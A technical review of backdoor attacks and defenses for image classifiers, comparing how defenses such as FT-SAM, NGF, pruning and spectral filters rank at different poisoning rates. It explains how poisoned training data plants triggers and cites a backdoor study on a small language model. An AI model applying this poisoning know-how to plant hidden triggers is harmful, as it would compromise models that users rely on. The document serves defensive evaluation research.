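# How poisoning rate and attack type change the ranking of backdoor defenses

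## Attacks, poisoning rates, defenses and the scores used to rank them

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern (the trigger), the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. In a common example, a sticker on a stop sign makes an image classifier read the sign as a speed limit. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and it has produced many defenses. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test these defenses, covers 183 papers from 2018 onwards, nearly all of them from nine leading AI and security conferences.

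The ranking of defenses changes with the test conditions, including the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. This makes it harder to use a ranking to choose among the many defenses.

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They planted a backdoor with an attack called SIG, which lays faint stripes over an image. They then tried to remove it by training the model further on clean pictures, using several methods including sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT+SAM) and natural-gradient fine-tuning (NGF). The figures below are attack success rates (ASR), the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, so lower is better for the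 defender.

| Poisoning rate | No defense | FT+SAM | NGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.42% | 1.96% | 25.53% |
| 1% | 92.74% | 17.27% | 3.23% |
| 0.5% | 93.76% | 61.93% | 17.10% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, FT+SAM is the clear choice. At 1%, NGF already ranks above it. At 0.5%, FT+SAM leaves the backdoor working on most triggered images, and NGF is much better. FT+SAM keeps between 92% and 93% accuracy on ordinary images at all three rates and NGF keeps about 91%, so accuracy does not explain the change in ranking.

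Min and colleagues give one figure per cell and no spread over repeated runs, so some of the variation in the NGF column may be noise, although the 45-point gap at 0.5% is hard to attribute to noise. They used FT+SAM, their simplified version of the published defense FT-SAM, because the code for the original was not yet public. They found the original main setting too weak for CIFAR-10 and raised it from 2 to 8. The reversal therefore concerns these two implementations, which may differ slightly from what a practitioner runs.

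### How an attacker plants a backdoor

SIG is a data-poisoning attack, meaning the attacker changes only the training data. The attacker picks a target class and a trigger, then adds the trigger to some of the training images. In many attacks, the attacker also changes the labels of those images to the target class. The victim then trains on the altered dataset in the usual way. Because the trigger nearly always appears with the target label, the model learns to use it to predict that label, alongside the legitimate features.

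An ordinary accuracy test reveals very little about whether a network has a backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defenses, reports 93.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a normally trained PreAct-ResNet18 network. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FT-SAM, reports 93.44% for a network of the same design with a backdoor that worked on 97.71% of triggered images.

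Some attackers control the training as well as the data. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) call this setting outsourced training in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. A customer has a cloud service train a model and cannot audit the training. Three frequently studied attacks, WaNet, input-aware and BPP, come from this setting. The boundary between outsourced training and data poisoning is not firm in practice, and Min and colleagues count WaNet as a data-poisoning attack.

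### What a poisoning rate measures

Abad and colleagues define the poisoning rate as $p = M/N$, where $M$ is the number of altered samples and $N$ the number of all training samples. Zhu and colleagues also take the share of the whole training set. Dunnett and colleagues define it as poisoned samples over clean ones. If $r$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean, the share of the whole is

$$p = \frac{r}{1+r},$$

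so a ratio of 10% corresponds to 9.1% of the dataset, and a ratio of 1% to 0.99%. At low rates nobody need worry about this. The difference may exist only on paper anyway: Dunnett and colleagues ran their attacks with the BackdoorBench software, which selects the images to poison from the whole dataset.

Clean-label attacks are a more serious problem for comparisons. The attacker leaves every label correct, so all the poisoned images must come from the target class, and the size of that class caps the poisoning rate. The cap is 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, 1% on CIFAR-100, and about 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. On ImageNet-1K, Abad and colleagues could not match the poisoning rates of their other attacks with the clean-label attack Narcissus, even by poisoning an entire class.

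The same poisoning rate can describe rather different datasets. SIG, a clean-label attack, adds stripes only to images in the target class. On CIFAR-10, a 5% rate means about 2,500 striped images, or half of that class, and a 0.5% rate means about 250, or one in twenty. An attack that relabels its images can spread the same number over all the other classes.

Some attacks also alter images that the stated poisoning rate doesn't count. Adaptive-Blend is designed to get past defenses that look for poisoned samples as a separate cluster. In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it adds 150 poisoned images and 150 "regularization" images, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. Their tables list the attack at 0.3%, but counting every altered image would make it 0.6%.

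Abad and colleagues found that poisoning rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the defense literature. Only about 5% of the papers include a rate of 0.5%.

### The attacks that recur

Most comparisons use the same few attacks, which researchers classify in three ways. Dirty-label attacks change the labels of poisoned images to the target class, whereas clean-label attacks leave the labels correct. A trigger is static if it is the same on every input and dynamic if it varies with the input. It is local if it changes a small part of the image and global if it changes most or all of it.

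| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Labels | Trigger | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a small patch, such as a white square or a checkerboard in one corner | dirty | static | local |
| Blended | a second picture, often Hello Kitty, showing faintly through the image | dirty | static | global |
| SIG | faint wave-like stripes | clean | static | global |
| Label-consistent (LC) | a small pattern on an image whose own content the attacker has first distorted | clean | static | local |
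| SSBA | a barely visible pattern computed separately for each image | dirty | dynamic | global |
| WaNet | a slight elastic warping of the picture | dirty | dynamic | global |
| Input-aware | patch-like marks generated separately for each image | dirty | dynamic | local |
| BPP | slightly coarser color levels | dirty | dynamic | global |
| Narcissus | faint noise that the attacker has optimized to resemble features of the target class | clean | static | global |

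These distinctions matter because many defenses rest on an assumption about the trigger or the labels. A dirty-label attack leaves pictures of frogs with the label "airplane", which a person or a program may notice. LC avoids such mismatches by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. A model could learn that class from the images' ordinary content and ignore the trigger, so the attacker degrades the content first. A static trigger gives the defender a single pattern to search for. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the recent preference for dynamic triggers to the success of early defenses at finding the fixed patch of BadNets. The input-aware attack goes furthest in varying the trigger, since it is designed so that the trigger for one image fails on another.

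Attack names and categories vary between papers. Dunnett and colleagues call SIG "Signal" and abbreviate input-aware to "IAB", while Zhu and colleagues list the label-consistent attack as "CLA". Wu and colleagues classify SSBA, WaNet and input-aware as "static", and their "sample-specific" column matches the usual meaning of "dynamic". The label "local" for input-aware is also approximate, because its small changes can affect the whole image, as Dunnett and colleagues note.

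### What the defenses do and what they need

Most published defenses try to change a trained model so that the backdoor stops working, an approach called purification. The defender typically has the model's weights and a small set of clean samples, called the tuning set.

The simplest form of purification is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the model a little more on the tuning set. Zhu and colleagues studied why this often achieves so little. Against Blended at a 10% poisoning rate, with a tuning set of 5% of the training data, plain fine-tuning lowered the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They argue that the backdoored model already fits clean images well, so its training error on the tuning set is small, which makes the gradients small, and the weights hardly change. They also observed that the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor tend to have large weights.

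FT-SAM builds on this observation. It replaces the usual training objective with a two-level problem:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\ L(w+\delta)$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $L$ is the error on the tuning set and $\delta$ is a temporary change to the weights. $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, which lets large weights change more than small ones. At each step the method estimates the $\delta$ that raises the error most within the budget $\rho$, computes the gradient at $w + \delta$, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The method therefore changes neurons with large weights more than plain fine-tuning does. In the Blended test, the ASR fell to 4.91%. The budget $\rho$ is the setting that Min and colleagues raised from 2 to 8.

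NGF takes another route. As *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) describes it, the method retrains only the last layer, whose weights are $\theta_L$, with the update

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha F^{-1}\nabla L .$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. An ordinary gradient step omits $F^{-1}$. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ makes the step large in directions where the predictions respond weakly and small where they respond strongly. This is meant to reach a smoother region of the error surface than ordinary fine-tuning finds. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so restricting the method to one layer keeps the inversion feasible.

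Pruning defenses remove parts of the network instead of retraining all of it. Fine-pruning runs clean images through the model and deletes the filters in the last convolutional layer that respond least, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. It stops when accuracy on held-out clean images falls below a threshold, then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage from pruning. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) assumes that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. It searches for the changes that cause the most errors on the tuning set while learning a mask that keeps the model accurate despite them, then switches off the neurons with low mask values. Both methods need the model and a tuning set, but a few pruning methods, such as CLP, need only the model's weights.

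In adversarial unlearning, the defender searches for a substitute for the attacker's unknown trigger. Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (i-BAU) finds one small change that, when added to every image in the tuning set, makes the model err as much as possible, then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) instead looks for a separate change to each image that makes both the original model and the partly repaired one predict the same wrong class, because Dunnett and colleagues describe such agreement as more typical of real triggers than of ordinary adversarial noise. For both methods, the defender needs the model and a tuning set.

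Sample-separation defenses try to tell poisoned training samples from clean ones, then drop or unlearn the suspects. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on the fact that a model often fits poisoned samples faster than clean ones. It trains for a short time, sets aside the samples whose error has fallen most, and later trains the model to unlearn them. Decoupling-based defense (DBD) trains most of the network without labels, because poisoned samples cluster in the model's internal representation when training uses their labels. It looks for suspicious samples only when it fits the final classifier.

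All of this requires the defender to have the poisoned dataset. Someone who downloads a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) usually doesn't have it, and Abad and colleagues point out that they may not be able to get it. This situation is common, as Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. By contrast, a company that sends its own data to a closed training service can filter the data beforehand, but it cannot prune or inspect the model that the service runs for it.

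A single ranking can hide differences in what each defense is given. Zhu and colleagues compare FT-SAM with ABL, but ABL receives the whole poisoned dataset and trains a model from scratch, while FT-SAM receives a trained model and a clean tuning set. The size of the tuning set also differs between studies. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues allow 5% of the training data (2,500 images) in their main comparison, and Min and colleagues allow 2% (1,000 images). Dunnett and colleagues test 2, 10 and 100 images per class, or as few as 20 images in total on CIFAR-10.

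### How researchers score a defense

Attack success rate (ASR) is the most direct measure of the backdoor. Researchers add the trigger to test images and calculate the fraction that the model assigns to the target class. They exclude images that already belong to that class, since a correct answer on those would look like a successful attack.

An ASR after defense means little without the undefended ASR, the value before any defense is applied. In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, WaNet at a 0.5% poisoning rate succeeded on only 16.56% of triggered images without a defense. Lowering that to 1% would achieve much less than lowering SIG's ASR from 93.76% to 1%, although the final ASRs would be the same.

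Clean accuracy, the accuracy on images without a trigger, is needed because a defense could remove the backdoor by wrecking the whole model. Dunnett and colleagues report the relative loss, which is the drop in clean accuracy divided by the clean accuracy before the defense. This helps when models start from very different accuracies. The models of Zhu and colleagues mostly exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, but the same type of network stays below 60% on the harder Tiny ImageNet.

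Neither score tells whether the model now gets triggered images right. After a successful defense the stop sign with the sticker may no longer come out as a speed limit, but it could come out as a yield sign. Recovery accuracy covers this case: it is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true label. Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy. An image from outside the target class cannot count towards both ASR and recovery accuracy, so

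$$\text{ASR} + \text{recovery accuracy} \le 1,$$

and the gap between the sum and 1 is the share of triggered images that end up in some third class. Wu and colleagues found most of their results close to the limit on CIFAR-10 and far from it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They attribute the shortfall to the larger number of classes, which leaves more ways to be wrong.

Researchers can calculate ASR and recovery accuracy because they planted the trigger themselves. A real defender has no triggered images, so they can measure only clean accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that a defender can tune a method's settings to protect clean accuracy but cannot check whether those settings remove the backdoor.

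To put defenses in order, it is convenient to have one number. Zhu and colleagues proposed the defense effectiveness rating (DER), which Wu and colleagues also adopted:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0,\Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

$\Delta\text{ASR}$ is the drop in ASR after the defense and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ is the drop in clean accuracy, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Because of the two maxima, a rise in ASR does not lower the score and a rise in accuracy does not raise it. A defense that takes ASR from 1 to 0 without any loss of accuracy scores 1. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that reduces accuracy more than it reduces ASR scores below 0.5.

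Min and colleagues do not report DER for their SIG experiment, but their figures are enough to calculate it. At 0.5% poisoning, FT+SAM lowers ASR from 93.76% to 61.93%, a drop of 0.3183, and clean accuracy from 94.69% to 92.56%, a drop of 0.0213. This gives

$$\text{DER} = \frac{0.3183 - 0.0213 + 1}{2} \approx 0.65 .$$

NGF scores 0.87 under the same conditions. At 5% poisoning, FT+SAM scores 0.97 and NGF 0.85, so the ranking also reverses under DER. The reversal looks milder in DER, though. At 0.5%, a 45-point difference in ASR becomes a difference of 0.22 in DER, partly because the formula halves everything and partly because it gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR.

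## What theory predicts when poisoned samples are rare

When an attacker poisons fewer samples, the defender has fewer to find, but the model also has fewer to learn the trigger from. These effects push the ASR after defense in opposite directions, so a lower poisoning rate can make a defense look either better or worse. Researchers have mostly analyzed the two effects separately.

### What a detector finds and misses

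Suppose a defender screens the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with a detector that catches 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The 90% is the detector's recall. Its precision is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned, which depends on the poisoning rate $p$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Poisoned and flagged | Clean but flagged | Precision | Poisoned images missed |
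|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 67% | 500 |
| 1% | 500 | 450 | 2,475 | 15% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 45 | about 2,500 | 1.8% | 5 |

At the 0.1% rate, a defender who drops every flagged image loses 5% of the clean data and leaves 5 poisoned images behind, even though precision is only 1.8%. At the 10% rate, 500 poisoned images remain.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10, or 750 images, and then removed the 5,000 images that their detector scored as most suspicious. At most 15% of those could have been poisoned. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.90% to 85.06%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.64% to 85.05%.

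Low precision does more harm when the defender unlearns the flagged samples, as in ABL, because most of the unlearned images would then be clean. Falling recall is the main danger for a plain filter. If recall dropped to 50% at a 1% poisoning rate, 250 poisoned images would remain instead of 50.

### Why rare poison is harder to separate

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proves that one kind of filter keeps its recall under a certain condition. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, the filter takes the network's internal representation of every image (a feature vector), subtracts the class average, and finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. It removes the images furthest out along that direction, and the defender retrains on the rest.

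Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of one class, below one half. The clean features have mean $\mu_D$, the poisoned features have mean $\mu_W$, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The lemma requires

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

If this holds, there is a cutoff along the direction of greatest variation such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples lie within it.

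The $\varepsilon$ in the denominator comes from the covariance of the mixed class. With $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$, it is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The gap between the two groups therefore adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line joining their means. Clean images may already vary by up to $\sigma^2$ in some unrelated direction, such as background color. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the added variance stands out only if the gap is large. Otherwise, the filter uses the wrong direction. Tolerating more false alarms lets the defender move the cutoff inward, but it doesn't correct the direction.

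The constant 6 needs a correction. An intermediate lemma states that $\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \ge 2\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. The main result needs $4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, which the proof of the intermediate lemma does in fact give. Another step drops a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. With that factor restored, the argument works for a constant $c$ if

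$$c \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}+\frac{4}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is about 5 for very small $\varepsilon$ and passes 6 at roughly $\varepsilon = 5\%$. At $\varepsilon = 1/3$ it is 37.5, and the lemma as printed is false there. A one-dimensional counterexample has $\sigma = 1$, clean features at −2.83 (one third) and −0.71 (two thirds), and poisoned features at 1.41 (one third) and 3.54 (two thirds). The squared gap between the means is 18, exactly $6/\varepsilon$, and the overall mean is zero. Every cutoff either flags at least a third of the clean samples or misses at least a third of the poisoned ones. The conclusion for rare poison still holds, because 6 is large enough in that case.

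The share $\varepsilon$ refers to the target class and can be much larger than the poisoning rate. In a dataset with $K$ equal classes, an attacker who relabels images from the other classes produces a share of $\varepsilon = Kp/(1+Kp)$. A clean-label attacker, who alters images already in the target class, produces $\varepsilon = Kp$. For CIFAR-10 this gives:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Share of target class, images relabeled from other classes | Share of target class, clean-label |
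|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 33% | 50% |
| 1% | 500 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.0% | 1% |

For the relabeling attack, the required gap grows from $11.2\sigma$ at a 0.5% poisoning rate to $24.6\sigma$ at 0.1%. A version of the lemma for finite datasets raises the constant to 10 and requires the number of images in the class, $n$, to be at least of the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. The class must therefore contain at least on the order of $d\log n$ poisoned images. Image classifiers often have several hundred features, so a guarantee of this kind is unlikely to cover 50 poisoned images.

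Tran and colleagues tested the filter at rates that would now count as low. Their "5%" and "10%" are relative to the size of the target class, and equal about 0.5% and 1% of the whole dataset. In one test with "bird" as the target, the filter missed 7 of 500 poisoned images at the higher rate and 57 of 250 at the lower one, so recall fell from 99% to 77%, as predicted. But the 57 remaining images were too few to plant the backdoor again. The retrained network had an ASR of 2.00%, compared with 1.20% for a network trained on clean data.

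The gap between the groups also depends on the attack, so a large poisoned share does not guarantee detection. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images have nearly the same features as clean images of the target class. The spectral filter found no poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested, even though they made up 100 of the about 800 images in the target class.

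A defender can also correct for variation in the clean data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which clean features vary widely in every direction except the one that contains the poison. The plain filter then discards clean samples, so the poisoned share can only rise. SPECTRE, a later filter, rescales the features so that clean data vary equally in all directions, which makes even a small poisoned group easier to detect. If the poisoned samples distort SPECTRE's estimate of the clean variation, the rescaling flattens the poison's signal too, and the filter ends up choosing a direction at random.

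### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

The spectral lemma assumes that poisoned samples form a separate group. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defense needs some such assumption, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some ImageNet cat pictures and left the labels correct. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Similar training pictures could also arise without an attack, if someone photographed a cat wearing a hat.

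They also found a trigger that required no poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". A detector can't determine from the data alone that it should flag the hats but not the tennis balls.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against all attacks without some knowledge of the attacker, except when the set of possible data values is very small. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings.

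This argument applies at any poisoning rate, but the problem is probably worse when poisoned samples are rare. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs for good accuracy appear in only a few training examples. There may be a great many natural features about as common as a trigger on 50 images, but few about as common as a trigger on 2,500.

Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If $g(k)$ is the model's average output on examples with a feature when $k$ training examples contain it, the feature's strength is

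$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k).$$

The detector assumes that one more example of a strong feature changes the model a lot. Its estimates of this effect came from training 100,000 models on random halves of the data for each attack. The assumption failed in one of eight tests, a dirty-label attack at a 5% rate. Each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the model had already learned the trigger so thoroughly that extra examples changed nothing, which put the feature's measured strength close to zero. Too much poison can therefore be a problem for this detector, though training on random 30% subsets instead fixed it here.

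*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result more favorable to the defender for attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data. Because the attacker's training procedure learns the rule from labeled examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labeled observations as the attacker used can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule. A rule that takes fewer examples to install is therefore easier to reconstruct. The defender must still obtain representative triggered inputs with labels, and the result does not cover detecting or removing a backdoor.

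### Rarer poison usually plants a weaker backdoor

Triggered samples make up only a fraction $p$ of the training data, so a model can get all of them wrong and raise its average error by no more than $p$. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, turn this into a bound. For a sufficiently large fixed trigger,

$$R_{\text{trigger}} \ \le\ \frac{R}{p} + C\left(\frac{T}{p}\right)^{a}.$$

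Here $R_{\text{trigger}}$ is the model's error on triggered inputs, counting any answer other than the attacker's target as wrong, and $R$ is its error on all the poisoned data. $T$ measures how far the clean data extend in the trigger's direction, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the error measure. If $R$ is 0.01, the first term is 0.1 at a 10% poisoning rate and 1 at a 1% rate. When error ranges from 0 to 1, a value of 1 gives the attacker no guarantee.

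This upper bound allows a rare trigger to fail but does not prove that it must. Wang and colleagues do not establish when an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate approaches zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that a single poisoned sample can be enough. But the sample and the trigger may have to be much larger than any clean input, which would make them conspicuous.

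For a simpler class of models, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, derive how strongly the model responds to the trigger. They study linear classifiers with a squared-error loss and a trigger of strength $s$ in the training data. When $p$ is small, their formula reduces to

$$h \approx \frac{k\,p\,s}{1+m\,p\,s^2},$$

where $k$ and $m$ depend on the data and the trigger's direction. With a weak trigger of fixed strength, cutting the poisoning rate to a quarter cuts the response $h$ to about a quarter. An attacker can recover part of the loss by making the training trigger stronger. The best strength is $s = 1/\sqrt{mp}$, at which the response falls only with the square root of $p$, so a quarter of the poison gives half the response.

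That optimal trigger strength grows at the same rate as the gap in the spectral lemma. At least in this linear model, an attacker who strengthens the trigger to compensate for rarity also pushes the poisoned samples further from the clean ones. The peak that Flynn and colleagues prove concerns trigger strength, not poisoning rate, and they do not analyze any defense.

### Why ASR after defense can peak at a middle rate

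A defense rarely raises the attack success rate (ASR). With a fixed trigger, the undefended ASR usually falls as the poisoning rate approaches zero, so the ASR after defense must fall too. If the defense also works well at high poisoning rates, the ASR after defense must peak at some intermediate rate.

Suppose a hypothetical filter has a recall of 99% at a 5% poisoning rate, 60% at 1% and zero at 0.1%. On 50,000 images, it would miss 25, 200 and 50 poisoned images respectively. If the attack needs about 100 poisoned images to work, it succeeds only at the 1% rate. *PiDAn* (2022) reports a similar trade-off between evading detection and keeping the attack effective. Poison at a 5% rate could evade detection, but the attack success rate fell to 65% on an ImageNet dataset and 80% on traffic signs. Detectors that inspect the trained model also do better with more poison, according to *Improving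 the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025).

Fine-tuning can have a peak for a different reason. Zhu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning changes a model little if the model already fits the tuning set. Wu and colleagues found that a backdoored model classified 99% of the tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. The model at the higher rate has more errors to correct, so fine-tuning changes it more and may disturb the backdoor more. Below some middle rate, the fit can hardly improve further, so the main effect of lowering the rate should be a weaker backdoor.

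The position of the peak depends on the attack. In Min and colleagues' tests, WaNet had mostly stopped working at a 0.5% poisoning rate while SIG had not, so that rate may be close to the worst case for a defense against SIG.

### Predicted directions for each family

The table combines these results with the mechanism of each defense. Only the first row rests on a theorem about the defense itself.

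| Defense family | Prediction as poisoned samples become rarer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on learned features | Recall falls; ASR after retraining rises, then falls | The required gap grows as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but eventually too few poisoned samples survive to matter |
| Early-loss separation with unlearning (ABL) | Recall falls, and clean accuracy may suffer | The model sees the trigger less often and may fit it no faster than clean features; more of the flagged samples are clean |
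| Strongest-feature detection | Improves at first, then probably worsens | The trigger stops being saturated, but later has more natural rivals |
| Fine-tuning (FT-SAM, NGF) | ASR after defense rises, then falls | The model fits the tuning set better, but the backdoor weakens |
| Pruning without data (CLP) | Works better | Wu and colleagues find that a higher poisoning rate makes the backdoor harder for CLP to remove |
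| Pruning or adversarial unlearning with a tuning set (ANP, i-BAU, SAU) | Unclear | A weaker backdoor is easier to erase, but also harder to tell from ordinary sensitivity |

The ranking of defenses can reverse if these curves have different shapes. As the poisoning rate falls from 10% to 5%, for example, CLP should improve while fine-tuning gets worse, so CLP could overtake fine-tuning. The theory does not predict where any two curves cross.

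The theory also covers only some attacks. Wang et al. and Flynn et al. both assume that the attacker adds the same pattern to every poisoned input and changes its label. WaNet and the input-aware attack vary the trigger, and SIG keeps the labels correct, so neither analysis applies to them directly.

Most of these formulas use the poisoning rate, but the number of poisoned samples may matter more. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the two separately in 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and grouping the runs by poisoning rate showed no steady trend. Experiments on CIFAR-10 alone cannot separate the two effects, because the dataset's size is fixed and the number of poisoned samples rises with the rate. A 0.1% poisoning rate means 50 images on CIFAR-10 and about 1,300 on ImageNet-1K.

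## Experiments on fine-tuning and pruning at low poisoning rates

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked better at a 10% poisoning rate than at 1%. In most of their tests, it removed backdoors from heavily poisoned models but left those in lightly poisoned models almost intact. This is the opposite of what one might expect if a lower poisoning rate plants a weaker backdoor.

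The experiments used ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC) at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. LC stops at 10% because every image in the target class is already poisoned at that rate. The tuning set for the defenses was 2% of the images, held out from training.

They then tried the two simplest defenses. Plain fine-tuning updates every weight, and they ran it at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.03. Linear probing retrains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and they ran it at learning rates from 0.3 to 0.7. They focused on settings that kept clean accuracy at around 92%.

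At poisoning rates of 10% and above, linear probing brought the ASR of BadNets, Blended and SSBA below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Against LC, it also worked at a poisoning rate of 5%. Plain fine-tuning worked at these rates too, though not as well. Both methods failed against BadNets and Blended at poisoning rates of 5% and below, and against LC at rates below 5%. The same happened with two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and with ResNet-18 on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

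The table gives the ASR at the two lowest rates, along with two variants that replace the last layer.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defense | Linear probing | Plain fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 16.72% | 3.18% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.07% | 79.32% | 7.41% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 61.23% | 8.50% |
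| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46% | 93.72% | 75.99% | 49.80% | 6.48% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% | 21.04% | 5.58% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20% | 51.67% | 12.69% | 6.69% | 2.50% |
| LC | 1% | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% | 89.86% | 64.97% |
| LC | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.96% | 96.16% | 22.22% |

Plain fine-tuning leaves SSBA with an ASR of only 12.69% at the 0.5% poisoning rate. Min and colleagues attribute this apparent exception to the attack's initial weakness, since it worked on just half of the triggered images before fine-tuning.

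### Separate and tangled features

To find out why the poisoning rate matters so much, Min and colleagues looked at the features that the network computes just before its last layer. For the Blended attack at two poisoning rates, they plotted the features of half of the CIFAR-10 test images together with those of triggered images. They used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbors stay close together.

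At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed a group clearly separate from the genuine images of the target class. At 1%, they were mixed in with the genuine images.

The last layer takes only these features as input. If a triggered frog has practically the same features as a real airplane, any last layer that recognizes airplanes will also classify the frog as one. Linear probing cannot help, because it doesn't change the features. Plain fine-tuning can change them in principle, but in the picture for 1% poisoning it had barely done so, and the two groups were still mixed.

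The explanation is less complete at a 10% poisoning rate. The triggered images form a separate group, so the last layer can relabel them without harming the target class. But the tuning set contains no triggered images, so it doesn't directly train the last layer to do this. The large learning rates may overwrite the relevant weights.

Min and colleagues don't derive why the features separate at high rates. One plausible reason is the make-up of the target class. When the attacker relabels images from other classes, about half of the training images labeled "airplane" carry the trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, but only about one in eleven at 1%. A network trained on thousands of triggered images would be more likely to develop features just for them.

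The t-SNE plots are also weaker evidence than a direct measurement. ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image, and t-SNE reduces these to two dimensions, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full space. A better check would be to train a linear classifier on the full features to tell triggered images from genuine target-class images.

### Replacing the last layer

If tangled features are the problem, a defense that forces the features to change should work better. Min and colleagues first kept the backdoored last layer fixed and retrained the rest of the network, but this did not change the features enough. They reasoned that the old last layer limited the change, since features that suit it already give low error on clean images.

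FE-tuning and FT-init therefore both replace the last layer with random weights. FE-tuning freezes this new layer and trains the rest of the network, so the features have to change to fit it. FT-init trains the whole network, including the new layer.

FE-tuning brings the ASR below 10% in six of the eight tests in the table. FT-init does so only for SSBA at 0.5%, where the backdoor was already weak. This difference makes sense if removing the backdoor depends on changing the features, because the new last layer in FT-init can adapt to the old features, so they need to change less. The t-SNE plots are consistent with this, since triggered images are separate from the target class after FE-tuning but still mixed in with it after FT-init.

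FE-tuning works less well against LC, leaving it at 64.97% at the 1% poisoning rate and 22.22% at the 0.5% rate, so moving the features this way is not always enough.

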